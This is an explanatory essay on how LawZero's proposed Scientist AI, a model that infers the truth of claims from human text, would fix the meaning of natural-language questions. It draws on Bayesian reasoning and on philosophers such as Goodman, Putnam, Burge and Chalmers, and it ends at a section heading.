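# Fixing the meaning of natural-language questions put to AI models that infer truth from human text

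## What a latent-truth world model is and what it is asked

A latent-truth world model is an AI model that infers whether claims are true from evidence, including what people have said. It treats the truth of each claim as a latent variable, meaning one that never appears in the data but helps to explain it. A user could type a sentence in plain English and get back the probability that it is true. The main proposal of this kind is the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025.

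A latent-truth world model learns its sentences from human writing, so its answers mean only what human usage has fixed. That usage is often vague or ambiguous, changes over time, and sometimes rests on a mistake. A well-calibrated probability doesn't help someone who meant a different question, so it matters how the model turns a string of words into a claim about the world.

### Predicting text and judging truth

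An ordinary language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. The probability it gives to "flat" after "The Earth is" reflects how often writers continue that way in similar passages. The Earth's shape affects that probability only by influencing what people write.

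LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Scientist AI receives the sentence "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs 0.05, the probability of rain. A language model also assigns numbers to that sentence, but they measure how likely the words are to follow one another.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, traces two problems to training on raw text. First, people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns to predict their text also learns how they pursue their goals. Second, much of what they write is false. If the internet filled up with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a model trained on it would come to say the same unless its developers corrected it afterwards, and every further copy of the sentence would make the correction harder.

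A text predictor may still track truth internally when that helps it predict the next word, so this contrast can be overstated. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect in a toy world where every subject has exactly one correct attribute. Each training example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Some examples are truthful, and others are corrupted, with random attributes in place of the correct ones. The model can use the first pair to infer which kind of example it is reading, which makes the second attribute easier to predict, so representing truthfulness lowers its training loss. But in a corrupted example, the model does best by assigning less probability to the correct attribute. Its output is still a prediction about text, whereas the Scientist AI would use text as evidence and output a truth value.

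### Contextualization

Even when a statement is false, it is true that someone made it. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote, incorrectly, that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The first stage of the pipeline, contextualization, turns raw sources into records of who said what, which stay true whether or not the sources are right.

The mathematics of the design comes from *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which requires every record to be either a communication act or a factual observation. A communication act records that a named source uttered something, along with the venue and time, and may also note that the utterance made a claim about the world. A factual observation records a measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement, and is written in a reserved form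 called factual syntax. Everything else defaults to a communication act.

Factual syntax is also used for hypotheses about the world whose truth nobody has observed. So the syntax marks a statement as being about the world itself, but the statement may well be false.

The running example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². On a flat Earth, this acceleration would take the place of gravity. The contextualized record contains only the fact that the FAQ made this claim in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent hypothesis, which should receive a negligible probability because it fits so badly with the rest of the data.

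The line between the two kinds of record is less sharp than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues treat "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact that belongs in factual syntax, but it is hardly a single measurement, a program's output or a theorem. Elsewhere they say that scientific theories enter as communication acts, so the model need not accept the current consensus as ground truth. But they also allow the pipeline's designers to assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of science the model takes as given, and the definition doesn't fully specify how.

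### Valid statements

Bengio and colleagues start from a countable set of statements in natural language, mathematics or code. In the model, each statement *s* has a statement-variable *v*ₛ, which can only be 1, if what *s* asserts is true, or 0, if it is false. Users can combine statements with "not" and "and", so they can also query any logical compound of statements.

A valid statement must assert a determinate property of the world. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. "Hello!" is not valid because it asserts nothing, and neither is "Red is the best color", which looks like a claim but expresses a taste. Adding context makes both valid. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'", which is either true or false.

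Bengio and colleagues repair the sentence about red in two ways in different places. One repair is "Yoshua prefers the color red over others"; the other records that Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color". These have different truth conditions (the ways the world could be under which a sentence would be true). A man can praise red to please a friend, and he can prefer red all his life without mentioning it. Contextualization therefore involves interpreting statements as well as recording them. The second repair only records what was said, but the first interprets it as a claim about a state of mind, which the model would infer and never observe under the paper's own scheme.

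The same device lets the designers avoid taking a side on whether moral sentences can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about that, but everyone can agree on whether a given person said "torture is wrong". Bengio and colleagues accordingly limit their accuracy argument to claims with a determinate truth value and promise no convergence on moral truth. The design does not avoid the question entirely, because when a communication act asserts a claim, the design introduces a variable for the truth of that claim. The contextualization process therefore still has to separate utterances that make claims from utterances that only seem to.

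### Prior and posterior

The model's target is a probability distribution over whole worlds, where a world settles the truth value of every statement and also which causal models hold. A causal model here is a program that specifies how each variable depends on others and on chance. The prior, P₀, gives the probabilities before any data. Bengio and colleagues want it broad and neutral, and suggest one that favors causal models with short descriptions. The dataset Dₙ is a sequence of *n* statements observed to be true. The posterior is the prior conditioned on that dataset:

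Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

Contextualization makes this step legitimate. Raw text contains both "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", which cannot both be true, so the model could not condition on the pair. Contextualization turns them into records that one source said the first and another said the second, which are compatible.

Bayes' rule then shows what a flood of flat-Earth text would do. Write F for "the Earth is flat" and *c* for the record that some source said so. Then

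odds of F after seeing *c* = odds of F before × P(*c* | F) / P(*c* | not F)

If the people who write such text would do so whatever the planet's shape, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. A million copies from the same people barely change them either. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that the copies would make the model's representation of the people who make the claim more precise, but would not necessarily raise the probability it assigns to the claim.

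The word "necessarily" is needed because the model can misjudge that fraction. It has to learn the fraction too, from how well each source's other statements fit the evidence, which is why the records include names, venues and dates. If it mistakes an unreliable source for a reliable one, it can reach a false conclusion even from a dataset in which every record is true.

### From a query to an answer

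The second stage is the Predictor, written Q. It takes a statement *y* and an optional context *x*, which it treats as given, and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the posterior probability Pₙ(*y* | *x*). Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches its minimum only when Q matches the posterior on every query. They call such a Predictor honest in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models it considers, and never on the consequences of giving them. An honest answer can still be wrong, because the posterior may be mistaken when data are scarce or the prior is bad, and because Q only approximates the posterior, which nobody can compute exactly.

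Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all the training records are communication acts, so a model could become very good at predicting what people say while getting almost no training on factual syntax, the form users' questions will take. The third component, the Explainer, addresses this problem. It is a generative model that proposes latent statements relevant to a query, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Whenever the query involves a communication act that asserts X, the Explainer must include X itself among its proposals.

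For the FAQ record, then, the Explainer has to propose that the Earth really accelerates upward. It might add that the FAQ's writers sincerely believe this, or that they are joking. Training adjusts the probabilities of these statements according to how well they help explain the records. Bengio and colleagues expect statements about the world to provide much of the explanation, because a single fact can account for what many separate sources say, while explanations based on the speakers need a new story for each one. They call this an assumption that needs testing. They also expect this explanatory role to keep each variable's meaning fixed, which they call semantic anchoring.

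The Explainer has a second job once training is over. Considering every possible latent statement is out of the question, so the Explainer samples a few sets of them, the Predictor evaluates each set, and the system averages the results. Roughly, with *z*ₖ for the *k*-th of K sampled sets together with their truth values,

Q(*y* | *x*) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ Q(*y* | *x*, *z*ₖ)

For example, a proof sketch is a useful *z* because someone who has one can be surer of a conjecture than someone judging it at a glance. The Explainer need not be trustworthy, since the Predictor evaluates every statement it proposes.

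Finally, the Scaffold, LawZero's name for the code around the Predictor, decides whether to release the number. The Predictor never abstains by itself, but the Scaffold can return the symbol "noprediction" instead, for instance when a guardrail predicts too much harm from answering.

Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public query the system only in "fact mode", which uses factual syntax. In that syntax, "The Earth is flat" should get a probability near 0. "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ will state next year that the Earth is flat" should get one near 1. Both answers are correct, but a user who wants the first and gets the second is being told about human opinion.

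### Finding the reading and judging it

Whether a sentence is true can depend on what the speaker means by it, which the account so far has ignored. One example is the FAQ's sentence that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The Flat Earth Society means that the whole Earth moves upward through space, faster and faster, which is false. But in general relativity, anything at rest on the ground does accelerate upward at 9.8 m/s² relative to free fall, and an accelerometer lying on a table measures this acceleration. A physics lecturer could say the same sentence, a little provocatively, and be right.

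The sentence has two readings, where a reading is one definite set of truth conditions that a sentence could express. Answering a query therefore takes two steps. The system has to find out which reading the asker intends, and it has to judge whether that reading holds. Where several readings are live, the answer should weigh them:

**P(*s* is true) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *s*, context) × P(*r* holds | data)**

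The first factor is the probability that sentence *s*, in this context, expresses reading *r*. The second is the probability that the world is as *r* requires. (Any facts that the query supplies as given belong in the second factor too.)

The first factor can change the answer greatly. In an invented example where the society's reading is certainly false and the relativistic one is certainly true, the answer equals the probability of the relativistic reading. That probability might be 0.01 if the query mentions the FAQ, 0.9 if the query appears in the notes of a relativity course, and 0.05 if there is no context. LawZero also gives 0.05 for rain in Montreal on New Year's Day 2030, but that figure reflects uncertainty about the weather. The 0.05 here reflects only uncertainty about which reading is meant, so more knowledge of physics would not change it, whereas one clarifying word from the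 user would move it to 0 or 1.

The formula is the law of total probability with three simplifying assumptions: the list of readings is complete, the asker intends exactly one of them, and learning which one gives no further evidence about whether it is true. The last assumption is fairly safe when someone asks a question, but less safe when a well-informed person makes an assertion. Such people tend to mean things that are true, so learning what they meant is evidence for it.

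Bengio and colleagues do not write this sum down. Their formal model has one variable per statement and assumes that each statement already describes a determinate property, so it has no variable for the reading. They handle ambiguity through a separate condition, semantic coverage, which requires that the Predictor not confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data warrant it. Doubt about meaning then appears as a less extreme probability. They also remark that the posterior can include several interpretations of a description of harm. The sum states explicitly what these passages imply, and it helps locate a mistake in one factor or the other.

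The paper's accuracy argument is that Q approaches the posterior with more computation. This doesn't establish whether the variable named by *s* stands for what the asker had in mind. Bengio and colleagues address that by assuming that a Predictor with enough data and computation will have semantic coverage. They support the assumption with the linguistic skill of existing language models and with semantic anchoring, but concede that skill with language does not guarantee that a latent variable has its intended meaning.

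An implementation could include the readings in the model. "By this sentence the asker means *r*" is true or false, so the Explainer could propose it as a statement-variable like any other. But the requirement on the Explainer covers only the truth of the communicated claim.

### What exists so far

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but supply no finished algorithm, so it is still unclear how this component would make all its decisions about tastes, claims and established facts. They accept that it may introduce rare errors, and propose data-quality checks and more abstention in response. Their semantic assumptions are also untested, and they suggest comparing answers to factual and communication-act versions of the same claim and checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They plan to train the Predictor from scratch, but note that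 fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, LawZero's July 2026 press release for the safety paper, likewise presents the experiments as proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. As of 25 November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no code, contextualized dataset or trained Predictor, but it omitted the July paper, so it may have been out of date. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

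## How human usage is meant to fix what the model's variables mean

In ordinary machine learning, a variable gets its meaning from labeled examples. Doctors might label a few thousand scans, for instance, to define a variable for "this scan shows a tumor". A latent-truth world model cannot work this way, because nobody has labeled most of the things its variables are about. Bengio (2025), in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), described a substitute in which a piece of text specifies what each variable is supposed to represent.

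A latent variable named "Copper conducts electricity" may not have that meaning in the model. The rules of probability allow it to behave like a variable for "Most textbooks say that copper conducts electricity", or for some stranger claim that agrees with the intended one wherever there are data. Semantic anchoring is the claim that a variable's meaning is fixed by everything the variable must explain.

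### The anchoring argument

The design uses the same words in two ways. "Copper conducts electricity" appears inside records of what people said, such as "A 2015 textbook stated: Copper conducts electricity", and it also appears on its own, in factual syntax, as the name of the latent fact. Bengio and colleagues expect the model to learn one shared representation for both uses, because that compresses the data best. The model already has to learn what the claim about copper means to predict what else the textbook says, so storing a second, unrelated meaning for the same words would be wasteful.

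A shared name helps only if training uses the latent fact. Requirement 4.6 is meant to ensure this by making the Explainer propose X itself whenever a source asserts X. Every record like the textbook one then also trains the model's estimate of whether copper conducts. Otherwise, the model could fit the record by learning about textbooks alone. Programmers can enforce this rule and check that the system obeys it, but it guarantees only that a separate variable exists and takes part in training. The variable's meaning still has to come from the surrounding evidence.

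For copper, that evidence includes paraphrases ("Current flows easily through copper"), translations, entailments ("A copper wire can carry a current"), contradictions ("Copper is an insulator") and readings from electrical meters. A variable that actually meant "textbooks say that copper conducts" would explain the textbooks but not the meter readings. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the reuse of words across many contexts anchors what the variables mean.

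The next premise, Assumption 4.10, is that with enough data, the causal models that dominate the posterior will typically give latent facts a central explanatory role, because one fact can account for what many sources say. Suppose 900 of 1,000 independent sources say copper conducts and 100 say it doesn't. Encoding their answers as coin flips takes 1,000 bits. Stating the fact and its link to testimony might take 50 bits. Encoding the answers then takes about 469 more if the code assumes sources are right 90% of the time, for a total of about 519.

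Bengio and colleagues give two further reasons. The first is that facts usually come earlier in the causal chain than statements, since the state of the world shapes what people believe and beliefs shape what they say. The second is that facts constrain one another. One person can say that copper is a conductor and another that it is an insulator, but it can't be both.

However, the single variable "educated people believe that copper conducts" would save about as many bits in explaining the 1,000 statements as the fact that copper conducts. A widespread belief is also a property of the world, so Assumption 4.10 could be true of a model whose variables mostly track belief. To distinguish the fact from the belief, the model needs evidence that doesn't depend on common opinion, such as the meter readings, or evidence about how people came to hold the belief.

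A similar doubt affects the toy world in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, where representing truthfulness makes the second attribute easier to predict. The improvement is one bit when half the examples are truthful and 0.08 bits when 99% are. This supports the idea that a latent truth variable can be useful for prediction. But in that world the true attribute is also the one that appears most often with its subject, so we can't tell from the result whether the model has learned "true" or "usually said".

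Assumption 4.11, that a Predictor with enough data and computation will have semantic coverage, extends the argument to sentences that nobody has written. Language is compositional, so the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they combine. A model that has learned "copper", "conducts" and "on Pluto" from other sentences should be able to interpret "Copper conducts electricity on Pluto". Bengio and colleagues add that this works only to the extent that the model has learned and respects the anchoring constraints.

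They also argue that the Predictor need not lose the linguistic skill of existing language models. One could recover ordinary text prediction by asking it, for each possible next word, whether the text continues with that word. They have not tested whether current training methods would achieve this.

The informal arguments for these two untested assumptions are less independent than they look, because Bengio and colleagues use anchoring to argue for both and use Assumption 4.10 to argue for anchoring. When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hard, Bengio named this one, saying he had arguments that a latent variable's meaning shouldn't drift but could not completely rule out that it would.

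### What text alone can't settle

There is also a limit that more data and computation cannot remove. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, study how well any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. Write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context. The uncertainty about meaning that remains after seeing the words splits into two parts:

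H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context. The second is what only the context can resolve. When the number of possible meanings, |M|, is finite, the probability *p* of picking the right one obeys

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)] / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. For example, if there are five possible meanings and the words leave one bit of uncertainty, no system can pick the intended meaning more than about 83% of the time, however much text it has read.

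This does not refute Assumption 4.11. Contextualized records keep some of the context, such as the source, venue and date. Semantic coverage only requires the Predictor not to exclude the intended meaning, and a Predictor that divides its probability among the five meanings could satisfy that requirement. But it would stay uncertain unless someone supplied more context.

### The price of a hidden exception

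Numbers make the compression argument easier to judge. The simplest prior that favors short descriptions gives a causal model W a probability proportional to 2^(−L(W)), where L(W) is the length of its description in bits, so each extra bit halves that probability.

Now take the sentence "This piece of copper conducts electricity". Under the plain meaning, it is true if the piece lets current through. Under a deviant meaning it is the same, except that for copper on Pluto it is true if the piece *blocks* current. The deviant meaning needs an extra clause in the program. If that clause costs 30 bits (an invented but reasonable figure), then

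odds of deviant to plain = 2^(−30) × P(data | deviant) / P(data | plain)

Since 2^30 is 1,073,741,824, the deviant meaning starts about a billion times less likely. It can overcome this only by explaining the data better.

An exception that conflicts with the data gets an even larger penalty. Suppose the exception concerned copper in Chile, and each Chilean record had probability 0.9 under the plain meaning and 0.1 under the deviant one. Each record would add 3.2 bits to the deviant meaning's penalty, so ten records would more than double the original penalty.

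Some exceptions are real, though. Dry wine, unlike a dry towel, is mostly water, so a model of the word "dry" needs a special clause for wine. If that clause also takes 30 bits to specify and makes each relevant record twice as likely, 40 records turn the odds to about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. The model could learn the irregularities of human language this way.

With only 20 such records, however, the correct meaning would still be behind by about 1,000 to 1. The prior strongly favors simple meanings, which protects against invented exceptions but makes real ones harder to learn. People don't always intend the simple meaning, so for a rare usage, the prior could lead the model to confidently exclude the intended one. This would violate semantic coverage, which allows the model to do so only because of the data.

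All of this concerns the ideal posterior, and a trained neural network may not penalize complexity in the same way. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability the models gave the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%.

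With random errors, the largest of the four main models, at 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, no model scored above 48.8%, so none preferred the truth. (Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter.)

Krestnikov then made a false multiplication rule longer by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If training penalized description length, the preference for the correct answer should have grown with the number of constants. At 86 million parameters it did not grow, with scores of 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%.

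These models were ordinary text predictors, trained without contextualization on data in which truth and error were equally common, so a Scientist AI could behave differently. But a hidden exception is also a consistent false rule. The experiment gives no evidence that ordinary training penalizes such rules for being long, so LawZero would have to show that its own training does.

### Exceptions that no record touches

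Nobody has tested copper on Pluto. If the exception also leaves every other record unchanged, the plain and deviant meanings give the data exactly the same probability, and the odds stay at 2^(−30). A thousand times more data from Earth would not change them. There may also be many such exceptions. A million different ones covering the same question, each needing 30 extra bits to state, would together have about a thousandth of the plain meaning's weight.

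The classic case is from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before some future time *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Both words fit all the observations equally well, but an emerald first examined after *t* will be grue only if it is blue.

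Goodman argued that "grue" is not inherently more complicated than "green" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the words we start with. He defined "bleen" as blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time.

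Description lengths have the same weakness. In a language with a short built-in word for the Pluto exception, the deviant meaning would have a short description and the plain one might need the extra 30 bits. By a standard theorem, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which enough evidence can outweigh. But when no record bears on a question, there is no such evidence, and the choice of language can decide the answer.

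Goodman proposed that we should prefer words that people have relied on in past predictions, such as "green". The Scientist AI can have some of this preference because its statements are in natural language, mathematics and code. Since "green" is one short word in English and "grue" takes a sentence to explain, there is reason to expect the prior to favor human meanings, but only if the designers measure length in a language where human words are short.

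Another part of the design rules out only some versions of grue. Bengio and colleagues require every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable, which expresses the assumption that causal laws don't change over time. This blocks a law that is replaced at time *t*, but not a single mechanism that takes the date as an input and gives different results before and after *t*. It also doesn't block the Pluto exception, which doesn't mention time.

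### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis looked for the missing preference in the world itself. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he argued that some properties are more natural than others and so are more eligible to be what our words mean. Green things, for example, resemble each other in a way that grue things do not. On this view, a word refers to whichever candidate best combines naturalness with fit to usage.

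The second paper responds to an argument by Hilary Putnam that also threatens semantic anchoring. If an interpretation of a language makes all its accepted sentences true, we can swap the objects that some words refer to and adjust every other word to match. The same sentences stay true, and every entailment and contradiction survives, so checking that sentences cohere can't reveal the swap. Lewis replied that the swapped interpretation is a worse candidate because it assigns wildly unnatural properties to words.

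The description-length prior is the closest thing in the Scientist AI to Lewis's naturalness. Lewis suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition is in terms of the most basic properties, such as mass and charge. He left vague how to trade naturalness against fit, and the prior makes this precise by measuring both in bits. But the prior measures length in human languages and code rather than in terms of the most basic properties, so it could disagree with Lewis's measure about which properties are more natural.

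Lewis's account also leaves some ordinary meanings open. When a cook asks whether a tomato is a vegetable, the intended category depends on how people prepare and serve food, but botany offers a similar category that is more natural. Only usage can favor the cook's meaning, so the model needs enough examples of people talking about cooking to outweigh the greater naturalness of the botanical category.

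### Samples and experts

Putnam's earlier work helps explain why a model could refer to things without knowing much about them. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same as H₂O. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, an English speaker on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts about what they called "water". Putnam argues that the speaker on Earth was still talking about H₂O and the duplicate about XYZ.

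On Putnam's account, what "water" means depends on the actual liquid around the speakers. Someone can explain the word by pointing at a sample, and it then applies to whatever is the same liquid as that sample. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a long scientific investigation, and later discoveries can overturn the answer. Putnam's general conclusion, that what we mean depends partly on things outside our heads, is known as externalism. "We're all externalists now," according to the philosopher Sawyer, quoted in New Statesman (2025).

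This fits how the Scientist AI treats measurements and scientific theories. Measurements of real samples can be evidence against what everyone says about water, and the claim that a given liquid is water remains a hypothesis that new evidence can revise.

Putnam's Twin Earth example is a problem for the idea that a variable's role in the data is enough to fix its meaning. Suppose we trained one model on Earth's writings from 1750 and another on Twin Earth's, and the two collections matched word for word. With the same training, the models would be identical, and "water" would play the same role in each. If Putnam is right, their variables would still refer to different liquids. This matters little to a user on Earth, whose word "water" is tied to the same lakes as the training data. But the compression argument leaves out this connection to the lakes, which is where the meaning comes from.

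Samples also leave open which kind of sameness matters. A glass of lake water is a sample of H₂O, but also of a drink and of a mixture containing minerals and algae. Putnam jokes that the liquid in Lake Michigan was only dubiously water in 1950. Pointing at a glass doesn't settle how polluted a liquid can be and still count as water.

Putnam also admits being unable to tell an elm from a beech. Yet Putnam's word "elm" refers to elms, because that is what it refers to in the wider language community. An earlier paper, Putnam (1973), calls this a division of linguistic labor: every community has some words whose criteria only certain speakers know, and everyone else relies on those speakers.

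Much like Putnam, a language-trained model can use "elm" to refer to elms as long as its data connect it to people who can identify them. The names and venues in contextualized records help the model give a botanist's identification more weight than a poet's. But they don't show which kind of expertise the asker wants. Someone who asks "Is a tomato a fruit?" could want a botanist's answer or a cook's.

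### Deference to the community

Tyler Burge extended the argument about experts to ordinary misunderstandings in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A patient has many true beliefs about arthritis, but also believes that it has spread to the thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, because the patient was using the community's word and deferring to its meaning.

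Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same bodily history and inner experience, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments like the one in the thigh. Only other people's use of the word is different, but the patient's same words would express a different belief, which could be true.

This supports using the same words for a claim and for the latent fact. When the patient says "I have arthritis in my thigh", Requirement 4.6 introduces a variable for exactly that statement, which the model can evaluate using the community's meaning of "arthritis". The model can then explain the patient's words as a misunderstanding, without positing a separate disease for each confused speaker.

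But deference works only if there is correct usage to defer to, and a whole community can misapply a word. Deference also depends on the speaker. Burge's patient accepts the doctor's correction, but another person might reject it and say they were using "arthritis" more broadly. Both could produce the same record, "A patient said: I have arthritis in my thigh", and Requirement 4.6 would give both the same latent variable.

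## When sources use the same word differently

In the lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), the philosopher William James recalled a camping trip on which everyone argued fiercely about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk. A man walks around the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves around the trunk just as fast, so the trunk is always between them. The man plainly goes round the tree, but does he go round the squirrel?

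James answered that it depends on what "go round" means. The man goes round the squirrel if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel had been, so they had nothing left to argue about once they separated the two meanings.

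This is a verbal dispute, which the philosopher Chalmers describes in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) as a dispute over a sentence that arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in it means.

Scientists who agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit can disagree about whether it is a planet, because they define the word differently. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet of our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared other bodies from the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so astronomers who follow this definition write that it is not a planet. Some planetary geologists count any round body too small to be a star as a planet, so they write that Pluto is one.

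A latent-truth world model given text from both groups has to estimate whether "Pluto is a planet" is true, and the answer depends on which group's meaning of "planet" it uses.

### Barring the word

People often can't define the words they use, which makes it hard to check whether they mean the same thing. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. The narrator and a biologist could agree on everything about whales except whether to call them fish, and both might be unable to define "fish".

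Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't need definitions, the method of elimination:

1. Bar the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that the parties still disagree about, for reasons that are not verbal, and whose settlement would at least partly settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there is none, it is wholly verbal.

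Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether the defendant used the knife. If the astronomers and geologists stop using the word "planet", they have no sentence left to disagree about in this way. They may still disagree about which definition is more useful to science, but Chalmers does not count that disagreement, because settling it would only change how they use the word.

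When each side has a definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two new ones. For example, "planet₁" could mean a round body too small to be a star, and "planet₂" a body that meets the official definition. Both sides can then agree that Pluto is a planet₁ but not a planet₂.

Chalmers argues that the question of whether a planet is *really* a planet₁ or a planet₂ is only about usage. Someone who knows that Pluto is a planet₁ and not a planet₂ learns nothing more about Pluto by finding out which of them the word "planet" picks out.

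Usage can still matter a great deal, as Chalmers accepts. If a law bans torture, people can agree on everything the interrogators did, but whether the interrogators broke the law still depends on whether those acts count as torture.

The test can also fail when the language has too few words. If "good" were our only moral word, barring it would leave us unable to state many real moral disagreements. Chalmers expects such cases to be rare in English and to involve only words for very basic concepts. The test is also somewhat circular, since step 2 asks us to recognize a disagreement that is not verbal, so Chalmers offers it as a rule of thumb that uses clear cases to help judge unclear ones.

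People may also call disputes verbal too readily. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that philosophers tend to state their views carefully, so anyone who calls their disputes merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof. The same burden applies to a model that reads scientific papers, because if it could explain every disagreement as a difference in meaning, it would never conclude that anyone was wrong.

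### Sixty texts against forty

Suppose a model has read 60 texts in which geologists write "Pluto is a planet" and 40 in which astronomers deny it. As with the copper example, we can compare explanations by how many bits each one takes to encode these 100 assertions.

| Explanation | Bits needed for the assertions |
|---|---|
| One shared truth, with everyone 60% reliable | −60 log₂ 0.6 − 40 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 97 |
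| Two meanings, with each field 98% reliable | −100 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 3 |
| One meaning, with geologists right 98% of the time and astronomers wrong 98% of the time | −60 log₂ 0.98 − 40 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 3 |

Coin flips would take 100 bits, so a single truth with equal reliability explains almost nothing, even at 60%, the reliability that fits best. The other two explanations fit as well as each other, and a mistake by the geologists would fit just as well as one by the astronomers. We therefore can't tell from this sentence alone whether the two fields use the word differently or one of them is mistaken, even with a million more texts that show the same pattern.

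Whether the model infers a second meaning or a shared mistake then depends on its prior, which may favor the wrong explanation. Suppose a second meaning for "planet" takes 30 extra bits to describe, as the exceptions did in the earlier examples. If one in 50 of a field's settled views is wrong, a shared mistake among astronomers about Pluto takes only log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A shared mistake would initially be about 20 million times more likely than a second meaning. The model would be nearly certain that one field was wrong about Pluto, but it couldn't tell which.

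The Scientist AI's design has the same tendency. Because both groups use the same words, Requirement 4.6 gives them one shared variable, and the Explainer is not required to propose a second meaning as well. With only the shared variable, the model can compress the 100 assertions well only by treating one of the fields as wrong.

### Telling a second meaning from a mistake

One source of evidence is each field's reliability on other claims, which the model can learn from the source details that Bengio and colleagues put in each record. Suppose the astronomers made 50 other claims that instruments can check, and 49 were right. A model that assigned astronomers 2% reliability on all topics would need about 270 more bits to encode those results than one that assigned them 98%.

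This rules out fields that are generally unreliable, but experts in a reliable field can still share a false belief. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades while being right about much else.

It also helps to look at other sentences that use the word. The model pays for a second meaning only once, and can then use it to explain why the same geologists call Ceres and Titan planets. Separate mistakes would cost 5.6 bits each, so after six of them the second meaning is cheaper. (A single false belief behind all six would remove this advantage.)

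The strongest evidence comes from texts that describe Pluto without using the word "planet". If the astronomers meant the same thing by "planet" as the geologists and were wrong about Pluto, they would have to believe that it isn't round. Ten independent papers in which astronomers describe Pluto as round would provide about 56 bits of evidence against that false belief, since at 98% reliability each paper is 49 times more likely if the astronomers don't hold it. The prior favored the shared mistake by 24 bits, so the second meaning would end up about 32 bits ahead. Papers in which geologists describe Pluto's crowded orbit would rule out the opposite mistake in the same way.

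This applies Chalmers's elimination test to texts. It requires the data to contain enough descriptions that avoid the disputed word. That is more likely for Pluto than for a word like "intelligence", because the words used to describe intelligence are also disputed.

Even when the descriptions agree, a group may be misusing a word. Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, imagines a whole community that talks like each side of a dispute, and counts the dispute as verbal if each community would speak the truth in its own language. Chalmers argues that this misses some cases. Someone might think that "lie" covers any false statement, and then realize on reflection that an honest mistake is not a lie. That person used the ordinary concept all along but misapplied it, so they were wrong, even though a dispute with them about whether an honest mistake was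 a lie would have been verbal.

Burge's example of a patient who reports "arthritis" in the thigh is similar. The patient and the doctor could agree on every description of the thigh, and the model would still need information about whether the patient defers to the doctor's usage.

### Which meaning the user gets

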